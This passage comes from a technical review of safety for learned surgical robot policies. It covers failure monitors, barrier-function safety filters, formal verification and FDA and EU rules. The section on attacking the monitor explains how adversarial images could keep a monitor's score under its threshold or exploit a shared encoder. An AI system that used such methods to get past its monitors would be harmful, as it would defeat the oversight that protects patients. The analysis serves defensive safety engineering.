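The assumption of a steady rate is probably wrong for this attack. The students' reaction times varied by 1.1 seconds, so at a steady 8.3 mm per second the deviations should have varied by about 9 mm, but they varied by only 1.2 mm. If the two figures measure spread in the same way, the gripper had covered most of the distance before the students pressed the key, and it moved faster than the average at first. The error after one second could then be well over 8 mm.

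The two delays also start at different moments. Jin and colleagues measured from the start of the attack, while Huang and colleagues measured from the start of a failure, as judged by human annotators in the case of the physical robot. An attacked instrument may drift for a while before anyone would call it a failure, and the monitor's 0.98 seconds doesn't include that time.

### Why most alarms could be false

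Half of the runs in Thompson and colleagues' test, and four-fifths of those in Huang and colleagues', were failures. A policy good enough for surgery would fail far less often, and this changes what an alarm means. Suppose that 1% of runs fail. In 10,000 runs there would be 100 failures, and at FoMo-FD's wrist-view rates the monitor would detect about 96 of them. It would also raise false alarms in 2.5% of the 9,900 successful runs, or about 248. The share of alarms that are real would be

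95.6 / (95.6 + 247.5) ≈ 28%

With the averages over four training runs, the share of alarms that are correct drops to about 17%. If 10% of runs failed, it would be 81%. As the policy improves, a smaller share of alarms will be correct unless the monitor improves too.

False alarms would be frequent. The gallbladder phase that SRT-H performed has 17 tasks. If the monitor checked each task as a separate run, and each run independently had a 2.5% chance of a false alarm, about a third of these phases would include at least one. A surgeon who has dismissed several false alarms in a week may be slower to react to a real one.

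Thompson and colleagues account for the harm from false alarms when they choose a threshold. They minimise the number of missed failures plus the number of failures they expect false alarms to cause elsewhere, for example by distracting the surgeon. In the example above, the monitor misses about four failures in 10,000 runs. If each of the 248 false alarms had a 2% chance of causing a failure, together they would cause about five. Nobody has measured this chance, but 2% isn't absurd, because stopping halfway through a stitch can itself injure the patient.

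When an alarm goes off, the system could first slow the arm and alert the surgeon to check, then stop the arm only if the score stays high. This would make false alarms less disruptive but let a real error continue for longer.

### Asking several policies for their opinion

An older approach monitors the policy's uncertainty instead of the image. Developers train several copies of the policy on the same data, each from a different random starting point. The copies tend to agree on familiar input but may disagree on out-of-distribution input, so the robot can ask for help when they disagree.

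Thompson and colleagues used five copies of a network that guides a robot to pull tissue into a desired shape. They trained the copies entirely on a simulated block of soft material, then tested them on a physical dVRK with pieces of chicken and beef. The amount of disagreement among the copies was a poor predictor of whether a run would fail, but the change in disagreement after the first movement predicted failure much better.

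In 40 trials, the policy would have succeeded 47.5% of the time alone and succeeded 95% of the time with human help, including tasks that a person finished by steering the robot. The system used disagreement about position to decide when to ask for help. It asked in 19 of the 21 trials that were going to fail and in 4 of the 19 that were going to succeed. The robot therefore finished 15 tasks alone, a person finished 23, and two failed. This is good evidence that a robot can detect when it needs help on real tissue, but a person had to finish more than half the tasks.

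Empleo, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Uncertainty-Aware Learning of Robotic Suturing*, applied the idea to Diffusion Policy, in simulation only. Their robot inserted a needle into a phantom, and high disagreement was supposed to return control to the surgeon. In the tests they displayed the alarm but let the policy continue, so no handover took place. (The system also limits where the needle can move.)

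The copies disagreed strongly when the researchers moved the camera to a bad angle. But when the robot dropped the needle at step 8, the alarm came only at step 30. Empleo and colleagues suggest that the phantom or the instrument hid most of the needle, so the picture hardly changed. The alarm could come even later in a single run, because they applied the test to the highest disagreement found in 12 runs.

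They also describe a problem that better training won't remove. If the demonstrators used several good routes, the copies may give different outputs because more than one is correct. The robot would then signal for help in a situation it can handle, and a threshold high enough to prevent that could hide real uncertainty elsewhere.

In 2021, Kam, Saeidi and colleagues proposed a system for closing the vaginal cuff, the top of the vagina after the uterus is removed, that hands control to a person depending on how confident the robot is. *Confidence-based Intent Prediction for Teleoperation in Bimanual Robotic Suturing* (2025) cites an earlier version from 2018 for STAR. Huang and colleagues place this approach among the methods that learn from labelled errors or from recorded successes and failures of the task. Such training can make the confidence meaningful for that task, but someone has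 to collect the failures first, and the confidence may not drop for a kind of failure that is missing from the data.

Ensembles did poorly in the only direct comparison with FoMo-FD. Huang and colleagues adapted Thompson and colleagues' method to an ensemble of three ACT policies, which detected 32.2% of the failures with 2.5% false alarms. It caught 19 of 20 dropped needles but none of the 20 failures in the needle task with artificial blood over the image. Huang and colleagues had designed FoMo-FD themselves and used fewer policies in the ensemble than Thompson and colleagues did, so the size of the gap is uncertain. But the blood result points to a basic weakness of ensembles, because policies trained on the same demonstrations can all make the same mistake.

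A monitor can also check a single policy against its own behavior. In *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, Agia (2026) developed monitors that check general-purpose robots for inconsistent actions and stalled tasks. A policy that follows a false image smoothly to the wrong place would pass the first check. The second might catch it, but only after the robot had gone some time without progress.

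### What an attacker could do to the monitor

FoMo-FD's image tests used artificial blood, blur and a frozen picture, but no adversarial perturbations, so its 95.6% detection rate does not directly measure how well it detects attacks.

The monitor might easily detect a strong perturbation switched on in the middle of a run, because the compressed picture could change abruptly, much as it did when blood appeared and the alarm came within a tenth of a second. A fixed perturbation can be present from the first frame, which makes it harder to detect. The monitor compares each new picture with the frames just before it, and Huang and colleagues warn that the score may weaken when those earlier frames are already abnormal.

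The monitor also takes the policy's commands as given. If a false image makes the policy command a movement to the left and the arm follows it, the picture changes as expected for that command. The score might still rise, because the movement is unusual for that stage of a successful run. But the monitor covers only the next 0.4 seconds, and under the fixed attack in Jin and colleagues' observer test, the error grew by an average of less than 1 mm in that time. A change that small could look like normal variation.

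The policy and the monitor also share a DINOv2 encoder. This saves computation, but it means an attacker has to fool only one network instead of two. A perturbation that makes the encoder place tissue in the wrong position gives both the policy and the monitor the same false information. A white-box attacker could also search for a perturbation that changes the movement while keeping the monitor's score below the threshold. The threshold limits false alarms in normal runs but gives no protection against an attacker who is trying to stay under it.

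Ensembles have a similar problem, since a perturbation made for one copy of a policy may also work on the others, as happened with Diffusion Policy in some of Kalra and colleagues' simulations. If the perturbation shifts every copy's output in the same direction, the outputs will still match and no alarm will sound.

Giving the monitor a different encoder would make an attack harder, though perhaps not by much, because adversarial images often fool networks they were not made for. A separate camera with its own protected connection would be a stronger safeguard, because the attacker would have to alter both video streams to show the same false scene. If the attacker altered only the robot's stream, the monitor would still receive accurate video.

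## Can limits on motion contain a policy that has been misled?

A monitor raises its alarm after something has started to go wrong, and by then an instrument under attack may have travelled several millimetres. A motion limit acts earlier, because the software checks each command before the arm carries it out and changes any that would break a fixed rule. This check applies whatever led the policy to give the command, even if an attacker has completely misled it.

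The protection a motion limit gives depends on whether it covers the harmful movement and on where the software gets its information about the anatomy. Three recent surgical versions of such limits have run only in simulation or on phantoms, and their developers did not test them against adversarial images.

### Speed, force and workspace

The simplest limit is a cap on speed. If the instrument tip is limited to 5 mm per second, it can travel about 5 mm in the 0.98 seconds that FoMo-FD took on average to raise an alarm. The cap also slows correct movements, so carrying a fragment 50 mm to a container would take at least ten seconds.

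A force limit protects tissue more directly. In the earlier made-up example of a robot pulling too far on tissue, a limit of 4 N would stop the extra pull after 4 mm, even if an altered image made the tissue look slack. But most surgical robots have no force sensor at the tip. Software can estimate the force from the motor currents, though friction in the cables makes the estimate rough. The right limit also varies with the organ, the grasper and the step of the operation.

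A workspace limit keeps the instrument tip inside a box. Enforcing the limit requires only joint readings, so an altered image doesn't affect it. However, the box has to include everywhere the tip needs to go during the task. For Jin and colleagues' debridement task, the box would include the wound, so the limit would have allowed the attacked robot to drag the fragment across the wound.

Virtual fixtures are software boundaries fitted to particular structures. Kim, Iturrate and colleagues (2025) describe two kinds in *Safety-Ensured Control Framework for Robotic Endoscopic Task Automation*. A guidance fixture holds the instrument to a path, such as a planned cut, and a forbidden-region fixture keeps it out of a volume, such as the space around an artery. They object that the usual formulas come without proof and switch on abruptly at the boundary, which can jerk the instrument and damage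 tissue. If the tip reaches the boundary at 20 mm per second and the stop takes effect a tenth of a second later, the tip will be 2 mm inside.

### Slowing down before the boundary

A control barrier function answers both objections by slowing the instrument before it arrives. It is a function b of the instrument's position x that is positive where the instrument may go and zero at the boundary. For a spherical no-go zone with centre c and radius r, one choice is b(x) = ‖x − c‖² − r². The safety filter requires that b never fall too fast:

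db/dt ≥ −γ·b(x)

The gain γ is positive. Far from the zone, b is large and the rule allows a fast approach. At the boundary, b is zero and may not fall further. If the instrument starts in a safe position and its motion always satisfies the rule, b can't become negative.

Many commands satisfy the rule, so the filter picks the one closest to the policy's own. If the policy commands a velocity v_π, the filter finds the velocity v that solves

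minimise ‖v − v_π‖² subject to ∇b(x)·v ≥ −γ·b(x)

where ∇b(x) is the direction in which b rises fastest, which for the sphere is straight away from its centre. A command that already satisfies the rule goes through unchanged. Otherwise the filter removes just enough of the movement towards the zone and keeps the sideways part, so the instrument can slide around the zone.

Suppose a needle tip is moving in a straight line toward a vessel, b is the distance d between them in millimetres, and γ is 2 per second. The rule then caps the approach speed at 2d, which is 10 mm per second at a distance of 5 mm and 2 mm per second at 1 mm. If the policy commands 15 mm per second at 5 mm, the arm moves at 10, but a command of 6 is below the cap and goes through unchanged. A tip that starts 5 mm away and always moves at the cap is 0.7 mm away after one second and never touches the vessel.

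Now suppose the vessel is really 2 mm closer than the position stored in the software.

| True distance to the vessel | Speed cap if the stored position is right | Speed cap if the vessel is 2 mm closer than stored |
|---|---|---|
| 5 mm | 10 mm/s | 14 mm/s |
| 3 mm | 6 mm/s | 10 mm/s |
| 1 mm | 2 mm/s | 6 mm/s |
| 0 mm (contact) | 0 mm/s | 4 mm/s |

Given the wrong position, the filter allows the needle to enter the vessel. From a true distance of 3 mm, a tip moving at the speed cap reaches the wall in just under half a second and can continue to a depth of almost 2 mm without the software reporting a violation.

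An engineer who knows that the error is at most 2 mm can compensate by extending the no-go zone by 2 mm. But the robot then can't work within 2 mm of the vessel's stored edge, and it has to touch an artery to clip it.

The gain γ must also be low enough that the tip can't cross the boundary between the filter's checks. With γ at 25 per second, a tip 1 mm from the boundary may move toward it at 25 mm per second. If the filter checks only ten times a second, the tip can travel 2.5 mm before the next check and cross the boundary. In this one-dimensional case, the gain multiplied by the time between checks must not exceed 1.

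### SSP

Hu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *SSP*, built a filter that can be wrapped around any policy, because it needs only the policy's command. They tested it with a Diffusion Policy, a path-following controller and DEX, a policy that learns by trial and error with help from demonstrations. All three used the instrument's position and orientation rather than images.

The filter has to predict how a command will move the instrument. Hu and colleagues trained a small neural network on 100 demonstrations per task to make this prediction. They measured the network's largest errors and designed the filter to allow for the worst case within them. A second barrier keeps the instrument near the demonstrated positions, where the predictions should be accurate.

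Their theorem is that a robot that starts safe will stay safe. The proof assumes that the true error stays below the measured maximum, but a later error could be larger than any measured so far. The second barrier is meant to address this, but its limit looks loose. It allows a distance of 0.5 from the demonstrated states. If that is in metres, like the paper's other lengths, it is longer than the 0.35 m straight path in one of the tests.

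The allowance also covers only errors about the robot, and the filter treats the positions of the no-go zones as exact. These zones were spheres and cylinders whose positions the researchers had typed in.

In simulation, each policy ran 60 times on every combination of four tasks (reaching for a needle, picking one up, retrieving gauze and moving a block between pegs) and the two shapes of zone. The table averages the results over these eight combinations.

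| Policy | Runs that entered the zone, without → with the filter | Runs that finished without entering it, without → with the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion Policy | 87% → 7% | 10% → 41% |
| DEX | 69% → 0% | 24% → 77% |
| Path follower | 87% → 3% | 6% → 68% |

This is a large improvement, and for Diffusion Policy the filter added only about 2 to 3 milliseconds of computing time. But a real guarantee would have kept the rate at zero in every row. With Diffusion Policy, the only one of the three that learns purely by imitation, the instrument still entered the zone in seven of the eight combinations, and in the worst it did so in 18% of runs. The positive safety margins that Hu and colleagues say confirm strict adherence to the boundaries are averages over many runs, so they can be positive even when the instrument crossed a boundary in some runs.

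The robot also often failed to finish the task when it stayed out of the zone. When Diffusion Policy had to pick up a needle near a cylinder, the filter cut zone entries from 100% of runs to 5%, but the robot delivered the needle without entering the zone in only 12%. In more than four-fifths of runs, it stayed out but never finished.

On a physical dVRK, the researchers put a virtual sphere (radius 40 mm) or cylinder (radius 34 mm) between the robot and its target. DEX entered the zone in all ten trials without the filter and in none with it. They report no such comparison for Diffusion Policy, which had done worst in simulation. In a separate demonstration on a lung phantom, the path follower had to cut along a line that ran into a protected sphere (radius 90 mm), and the filter redirected it around the sphere. These zones are much larger than a cystic artery, which is a few millimetres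 across.

The unfiltered policies hit the zones because they had not been trained to avoid them, so they are a reasonable proxy for a policy that has gone wrong by accident. An attacker could cause worse failures by searching for commands where the filter's predictions are least accurate.

### Keeping a needle inside an ellipsoid

Empleo and colleagues paired their uncertainty alarm with a barrier that keeps the instrument in. Once a stitch has begun, the needle tip has to stay inside an ellipsoid around the entry and exit points, so that the robot can't yank the needle out and tear the wound. With distances x₁, x₂ and x₃ measured from the centre and half-lengths l₁, l₂ and l₃, the barrier is

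b(x) = 1 − (x₁²/l₁² + x₂²/l₂² + x₃²/l₃²)

which is 1 at the centre and 0 on the surface. The filter can stay on when a surgeon takes over, which would be useful in the first moments of a hurried handover.

This design needs no model of the robot's mechanics, but it assumes that the robot already has a controller that follows commanded velocities, that this controller corrects its errors quickly enough relative to the gain, and that outside disturbances stay below a known size. The last assumption may not hold on the dVRK, because it measures its joints at the motors and the cables between motor and joint can go slack. The 0.8-degree drift recorded on the RAVEN II would move the tip by about 2 mm if it occurred in a joint 150 mm from the tip.

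Empleo and colleagues could not run the filter live because the simulator managed at most one velocity correction a second, while the dVRK can take at least 100. Instead, they recorded a needle's path in the simulator and calculated afterwards what the filter would have done. It would have kept the needle inside the ellipsoid. But this calculation doesn't show how a live policy would react to the filter, since the policy would get new images after every correction and might keep pushing against the boundary.

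They placed the ellipsoid by hand. For real operations, they suggest either drawing it beforehand and using computer vision to align it with the patient, or having the surgeon set it on a screen.

### Cutting around a tumour

Kim and colleagues applied the same kind of filter to endoscopic submucosal dissection, in which a doctor removes an early tumour from the lining of the gut through an endoscope. The doctor marks points around the tumour and cuts along them to remove it in one piece, so that a pathologist can examine it properly.

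The researchers ran the study entirely in MATLAB, with a simulated three-joint arm and no learned policy. They joined the marked points into a cutting path and deliberately put some of the points too close to a tumour. A spherical no-go zone surrounded each tumour. They tried one tumour with two bad points, then two tumours side by side with the bad points inside one zone or the other. In all three cases the filter bent the cut around the zone.

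The guarantee again assumes that the arm follows commanded velocities quickly and that disturbances are bounded. The simulation left out the forces between the blade and the tissue. The software also received the position and size of every tumour in advance.

A more serious problem is that the rule limits only how close the tip may come to a tumour, so it would allow a cut outward through the wall of the stomach or bowel. A designer could add a barrier for depth, but would have to anticipate the need for it and determine where the wall is.

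### What happens when the proof meets a real camera

The clearest measurements of the gap between what is proved about safety filters and how they perform come from outside surgery. *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (Agarwal and Raghunathan, 2026) applied a barrier filter to π0.5, a successor to π0, as the policy moved household objects in simulation. At the start of each run, vision software found the object to avoid and fitted an ellipsoid to it. A tracking program then followed the object from the video, while the filter kept five ellipsoids on the gripper, wrist and forearm away from it.

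With the filter, collisions fell from 65.6% of runs to 27.3% across six conditions. A collision here means that the robot moved the object by more than 1 mm. Counting only runs with recorded contact, the rate fell from 53.9% to 13.2%. On a physical arm, the robot touched the object in 3 of 16 runs with the filter and 11 of 16 without it.

Agarwal and Raghunathan state that the proof assumes the object doesn't move, its shape and the robot's position are known exactly, the robot starts in a safe state, and a safe command always exists and is applied continuously. The working system didn't meet most of these assumptions. It estimated the object's shape from a depth camera, updated the object's position only every fifth step, and approximated how the forearm would move. When the filter could find no safe command, the robot carried out the policy's original one. In surgery that would be a poor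 choice, though stopping the robot can also do harm.

In one condition, collisions fell from 46.0% to 22.4% when the filter worked from camera images, and to 18.4% when the researchers gave it the object's exact shape and movement. Most of the remaining collisions therefore had a cause other than poor vision.

One kind of vision failure does not show up in the averages. In 6 of 624 runs, the software gave the hazard a plausible but wrong name, so the filter protected a different object.

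Extending protection from the gripper to the wrist and forearm also cut collisions, from 31.3% to 25.2% when the object was stationary. All three surgical filters constrain only a single point at or near the instrument's tip. In an abdomen, the instrument's shaft, a curved needle or held tissue could hit something while that point stayed in bounds.

### One camera for the policy and the boundary

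In the surgical tests, people supplied the boundaries, so an altered image could not have moved them. But Hu and colleagues plan to detect no-go zones from images, Kim and colleagues expect to locate tumours with the endoscope, and one of Empleo and colleagues' two suggestions relies on computer vision. Setting the boundaries from images would make these filters practical in an operation, but it would also expose them to the same altered images as the policy.

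Suppose an altered image makes a vessel appear 2 mm further away than it is. The policy sends the needle too far, and the filter calculates its speed caps from the same wrong distance, so both layers fail in the same direction. The attacker may need a perturbation that misleads both networks, but if they share an image encoder, as FoMo-FD and its policy did, a single error could be enough. Smoke that hides a vessel could also cause both layers to fail without an attacker.

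The vision software can also protect the wrong structure. If it mistakes the common bile duct for the cystic duct, it will draw the boundary around the cystic duct and leave the common bile duct exposed to the scissors.

A boundary that was correct at the start of the operation can become wrong, because tissue moves when the patient breathes and when the robot pulls on it. If the vessel approaches the instrument at speed w, the cap on the instrument's own approach speed drops from γd to γd − w. With a gain γ of 2 per second, a distance d of 2 mm and a vessel moving at 5 mm per second, the cap is −1 mm per second, so the instrument has to back away at 1 mm per second or faster. If its jaws are holding tissue attached to the vessel, backing away may pull the vessel too.

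Many harmful actions never cross a boundary. To clip the cystic duct, the robot must touch it, so the duct can't be in a no-go zone during that step. Clipping the wrong tube, closing the jaws too hard or cutting before the clips are in place can all happen inside the permitted region. Barriers can prevent some of these errors if a designer writes a rule for force or for the order of steps, but a rule about position doesn't identify which duct is between the blades.

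### Sensing that doesn't depend on the endoscope

The filter could use information from a source other than the camera. The joint readings already locate the instrument without it, but they contain no information about the vessel.

If the filter had two independent estimates of the distance, d₁ and d₂, it could cap the approach speed at γ·min(d₁, d₂). An attacker would then have to inflate both estimates to make the robot approach too fast. However, a falsely short reading from either sensor would slow or stop the robot, and frequent false stops would tempt people to loosen the limits.

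Several sensors could supply the second estimate, each with a weakness:

- An ultrasound probe can show a vessel beneath the surface, but it has to touch the tissue, and the software that reads its images could fail too.
- Near-infrared fluorescence, which STAR used to track its markers, can make ducts or vessels stand out with the help of a dye. It often comes through the same endoscope, so an attacker who controls that video may control both pictures.
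- A force sensor works in smoke and darkness, but it responds only after contact and can't identify what the instrument has touched.
- An X-ray of the ducts can help show which tube is which, but it is a snapshot, and someone has to match it to tissue that has since moved.

An ultrasound probe can therefore help with distance and an X-ray with identity. A force limit is a last resort if both are wrong. None of the three surgical groups tested a filter with a second sensor, so there are no figures for how much this would help.

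### Proving something about the network itself

A filter leaves the policy unchanged. Formal verification aims to prove that the network's output obeys a stated rule for every input in a defined set. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this from falsification, the search for an input that breaks the rule. An adversarial attack is a kind of falsification. If the search finds nothing, the network may still break the rule on an untested input, whereas a completed proof rules this out for the whole set. Verification can also check whether an output is acceptable, while the smoothing certificates for image models only limit how much it can change.

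*Constrained Reinforcement Learning and Formal Verification for Safe Colonoscopy Navigation* (Corsi, Marzari and colleagues, 2023) does this for a policy that steers an endoscope tip through a simulated colon. The tip moves forward at 3 mm per second, and at each step the network turns it up, down, left or right, or not at all. The colon wall looks bright when it is close because it reflects the endoscope's light, so the researchers wrote four rules of the same form. Under one of them, the network must not turn the tip up if the top of the picture is bright and the rest is dark.

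Training discouraged contact with the wall but did not forbid it. Each contact counted as 1, and the training method tried to keep the expected total below 500. Corsi and colleagues trained 5,000 policies, kept the 300 that most often reached the end of the colon, and ran a verification program on each. Only three of the 300 obeyed all four rules for every input the program covered, so a high success rate was a very poor guide to whether a policy obeyed the rules.

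Even those three proofs cover less than they seem to, because "bright" means a value between 0.8 and 1, and "dark" means one between 0 and 0.6. A picture with values between 0.6 and 0.8 falls outside all four rules. If a photometric perturbation or a weak lamp dims the picture by a quarter, a wall with a brightness of 0.85 drops to 0.64, and the policy may steer into it without breaking any verified rule.

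*Safe Reinforcement Learning using Formal Verification for Tissue Retraction* (2021) addressed tissue retraction two years before the colonoscopy work. *Deep Reinforcement Learning in Surgical Robotics* (2023) describes a method that penalised unsafe actions during training and then used verification to assess the finished policy. Corsi and colleagues say earlier surgical studies of this kind identified states that could lead to a violation but did not use the results to choose between policies.

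The colonoscopy network received 16 numbers, the average brightness of each square in a four-by-four grid. Corsi and colleagues chose such a coarse image partly because verification takes far more computation with full images. In a common type of network, each unit is either on or off for a given input. If k units could be either on or off across a set of inputs, an exact proof may have to consider up to 2^k combinations, which is about a billion for 30 units. The policies that Jin and colleagues attacked took in images of 150,528 values and used far larger networks. Verification programs have shortcuts that avoid checking most combinations, but these become less effective as the network and the set of inputs grow. A filter with a few inputs and one formula is much easier to check, which is a good reason to base the guarantee on the filter.

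The other problem is writing the rule, and faster computers would not solve it. With 16 squares, an engineer can define "close to the upper wall" as a range of brightness values. The equivalent rule for gallbladder surgery would have to cover every image in which the common bile duct lies between the blades, and nobody knows how to describe those images as ranges of pixel values.

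## What evidence do regulators and safety standards ask for?

No approval route is designed specifically for a robot with a learned suturing policy. US and EU law both treat the policy as part of a medical device and impose general duties on the device's manufacturer. Standards and guidance contain most of the detail about evidence, and a manufacturer may depart from them if it can justify another approach. Of the binding laws in the table, only the EU's AI Act mentions adversarial examples, and that provision doesn't apply to medical devices until August 2028.

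| Text | Status | What it covers | What it contains on altered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act | Binding law | Safety, effectiveness and cybersecurity of devices | General duties only |
| EU Medical Device Regulation | Binding law | Safety, performance and clinical evidence | General duties only |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Binding law, from 2 August 2028 for medical devices | Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity of high-risk AI | Names adversarial examples |
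| ISO 14971 | Voluntary standard | Risk management | Nothing specific |
| IEC 80601-2-77 | Voluntary standard | Safety of surgical robots | Nothing specific |
| IEC TR 60601-4-1 | Advisory report | Degrees of autonomy | Nothing specific |
| FDA guidance on AI-enabled devices | Non-binding, still a draft in October 2026 | Evidence over a device's whole life | Lists inputs crafted to deceive a model as a threat |

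Manufacturers usually follow the voluntary standards anyway. Under EU law, a device that meets a harmonised standard (one listed in the EU's Official Journal) is presumed to meet the matching legal requirement. The FDA keeps a list of recognised standards that serves a similar purpose.

### Getting a robot onto the US market

Most surgical robots reach US hospitals through the 510(k) route, in which the manufacturer shows that its robot is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale. A robot with new technology can use this route only if the technology doesn't raise different questions of safety and effectiveness. A learned policy that moves the needle itself probably does. The reviewer of an ordinary da Vinci needs to know whether the instrument follows the surgeon's hands, but for a learned policy they also need to know whether the robot chose the right movement.

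The alternatives are De Novo classification, for new kinds of device with low or moderate risk, and premarket approval, which is for the riskiest devices and usually requires clinical trials. In a De Novo decision, the FDA sets conditions called special controls, which later devices of the same kind must also meet. If those controls don't cover altered images, later robots could reach the market without being tested on them.

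The FDA is still working out what to ask for. In *FDA issues draft guidance for surgical robots*, Kelly (2026) reported in late September that the agency had issued a draft and planned a two-day public workshop on evaluating robots with autonomous or remote capabilities. According to RAPS's *Key groups ask FDA for limits, flexibility in robotic surgery device guidance*, industry and patient groups want the final version to limit the cybersecurity requirements and answer questions about animal testing and simulation. They may partly want to avoid duplication, since they also asked the FDA to align the draft with its other guidance.

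The FDA issued draft guidance on AI-enabled devices in January 2025. *FDA issues draft guidance on developing and managing AI-enabled devices* (Al-Faruque, 2025) describes 67 pages of advice on managing risks, data and the user interface from design to use in hospitals. The draft's cybersecurity section lists "model evasion", in which an attacker crafts an input to deceive the model. Finishing this guidance was a second-tier priority for the FDA in fiscal 2026. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that it is now a top priority for fiscal 2027, along with the surgical-robot guidance.

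Even the final versions of the guidance won't be legally binding. The law firm Knobbe Martens quotes the FDA's statement that guidance documents "do not establish legally enforceable responsibilities". A company that ignored them could still expect hard questions from FDA reviewers.

### Updates, generative models and cybersecurity

A manufacturer normally needs a new FDA decision before it makes a significant change to a device. A predetermined change control plan lets it get certain changes approved in advance. The plan describes the changes, how the manufacturer will test them, and how they could affect safety. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) is final guidance on writing these plans for AI software.

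The plan for a suturing policy might allow retraining on new demonstrations, as long as the new version still succeeds on a fixed set of clean tests. It would also need to include attack tests, because resistance to attack varied widely between random seeds in Kalra and colleagues' simulations. A retrained policy could therefore pass every clean test and still be much easier to mislead than the version the FDA reviewed.

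The FDA is also considering how to regulate generative AI, and in August it released a discussion paper for comment (FDA, 2026). According to National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the discussion paper proposes stricter scrutiny for devices with more autonomy or greater clinical significance. It also suggests a "competency assessment" loosely modelled on a doctor's training, with benchmark tests followed by confirmation in the clinic. Its definition covers any device whose output depends on generative methods, which would arguably include Diffusion Policy and π0. The paper sets no policy, and the FDA doesn't present it as draft guidance.

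Cybersecurity has a firmer legal basis. Since 2023, US law has required the maker of a connected device to have a plan for finding and fixing vulnerabilities, to provide reasonable assurance that the device is secure, and to list its software components. FDA guidance recommends a threat model, an analysis of who might attack the device and how. A threat model that covers only network attacks will miss physical ones, such as someone putting a printed patch in front of the camera.

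### The European rules and their new dates

Under the EU Medical Device Regulation (MDR), the manufacturer of a surgical robot needs a certificate from a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has authorised to assess devices. The regulation requires clinical evidence and reliable, repeatable software developed with attention to risk management and information security.

How much clinical evidence a manufacturer needs depends partly on the device's class. The highest class includes treatment devices with a built-in diagnostic function that largely determines how they manage the patient, such as closed-loop systems. It is debatable whether a policy that adjusts each movement to the latest image belongs in this class. If it does, the manufacturer will normally have to run a clinical investigation.

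Article 15 of the AI Act is the provision most relevant to adversarial images. The maker of a high-risk system must, where appropriate, take measures against "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake". Another paragraph requires the system to be resilient to errors and faults in its surroundings. A change in lighting could therefore come under either paragraph, depending on whether an attacker caused it. The article doesn't specify a perturbation size to test or a success rate to reach.

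The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and delayed these duties for AI in medical devices by a year, to 2 August 2028. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), a high-risk system placed on the market before that date comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A learned controller certified in July 2028 could therefore stay on sale without having to meet Article 15.

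The delay was partly due to missing standards. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one harmonised standard, on quality management, and were still developing the rest. Manufacturers preparing for Article 15 therefore had no harmonised test to follow.

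The Omnibus also changed what counts as a "safety component", one of two ways AI in a medical device can be high-risk. The regulation's introduction describes a safety function as preventing or reducing risks to people or property, and excludes AI meant solely for user assistance, automation or convenience. A monitor that stops the arm would clearly have a safety function, but a manufacturer might argue that the suturing policy it monitors only assists. Excluding the policy would be strange, because it moves the needle. The argument would be weaker if the company sold the policy as a medical device in its own right, because the Act covers such products separately.

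Medical devices may also get exemptions from parts of the Act. Mondaq's *Life Sciences Outlook 2026* (2026) explains that the Commission must specify by 2 August 2027 where the MDR already gives equivalent protection, so that the matching duties in the AI Act can fall away. The MDR requires information security but doesn't mention adversarial examples. If the Commission treats the two as equivalent, the most specific legal requirement on this subject could disappear for surgical robots, although the Omnibus forbids any reduction in the level of protection. (There is a similar shortcut for products that meet the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, but that law excludes devices covered by the MDR.)

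The MDR may change. The medical-technology chapter of the same *Life Sciences Outlook 2026* describes a December 2025 Commission proposal that would lower the risk class of some software and accept more evidence from bench and computer studies. As published, the proposal would also move medical devices to the part of the AI Act's product list where most of the Act's requirements don't apply directly. The European Parliament and the Council still had to approve it.

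### What the standards cover

ISO 14971 describes how to manage the risks of a medical device. The manufacturer identifies hazards, estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be, reduces the risks and checks that its measures work. To reduce a risk, it first tries to make the design safer, then adds protective measures such as alarms, and finally puts warnings in the manual. Once the device is on sale, the manufacturer has to keep collecting information about it. The standard doesn't set an acceptable level of risk, so the manufacturer has to choose and justify one.

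When nobody can estimate how likely a harm is, as with an attack on a learned surgical policy, ISO 14971 has the manufacturer judge the risk from a list of possible consequences. But the process covers only the hazards the team identifies, so a company that didn't list altered images as a hazard could complete every step without computing one adversarial perturbation.

IEC 80601-2-77 adds requirements for surgical robots to the general safety standard for medical electrical equipment. They cover hazards such as unintended movement and how the robot responds to failures. Under the general standard, the manufacturer must also show that the functions essential to safety keep working after a single fault. An altered image can send the needle too deep without any such fault.

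IEC TR 60601-4-1, an advisory technical report, helps manufacturers describe a device's degree of autonomy by identifying who monitors the situation, generates the options, selects one and carries it out. In supervised suturing, the surgeon might select the stitch while the policy generates and carries out the movement, and both would monitor it. This description clarifies who does what, but it doesn't show whether the surgeon can monitor well enough.

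None of the three documents includes tests specific to a learned policy. A 2023 guide from the US standards body AAMI on applying ISO 14971 to machine learning fills part of this gap, but it is also advisory.

### Building a safety case

A safety case could bring these requirements together. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Neither US nor EU law requires one for a surgical robot, though the FDA has recommended safety cases for infusion pumps.

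For machine-learned components, Hawkins and colleagues at the University of York published a method called AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) in 2021. It has six stages, which would look roughly like this for a policy that pushes a needle through tissue:

1. Define the component's job and the hazards it could contribute to. The policy moves the needle from one point to another, and the main hazard is a tip that goes too deep.
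2. Turn the robot's safety requirements into requirements for the network. If the tip must never be more than 2 mm too deep, the policy might have to keep its own error below 1 mm over a stated range of brightness.
3. Show that the training and test data suit those requirements, for instance that they include dim and bright scenes.
4. Justify the choice of network and how the team trained it.
5. Test the network against the requirements on data the training team hasn't used.
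6. Show that it still works on the complete robot, and what happens when conditions go outside the stated range.

AMLAS was designed mainly for networks trained in advance on labelled examples. Imitation learning trains a policy this way, but once the policy is in use, its actions affect the next image it receives. A small error on recorded frames therefore doesn't prove that the robot will place the needle correctly, and the fifth stage of AMLAS would need runs on a physical robot.

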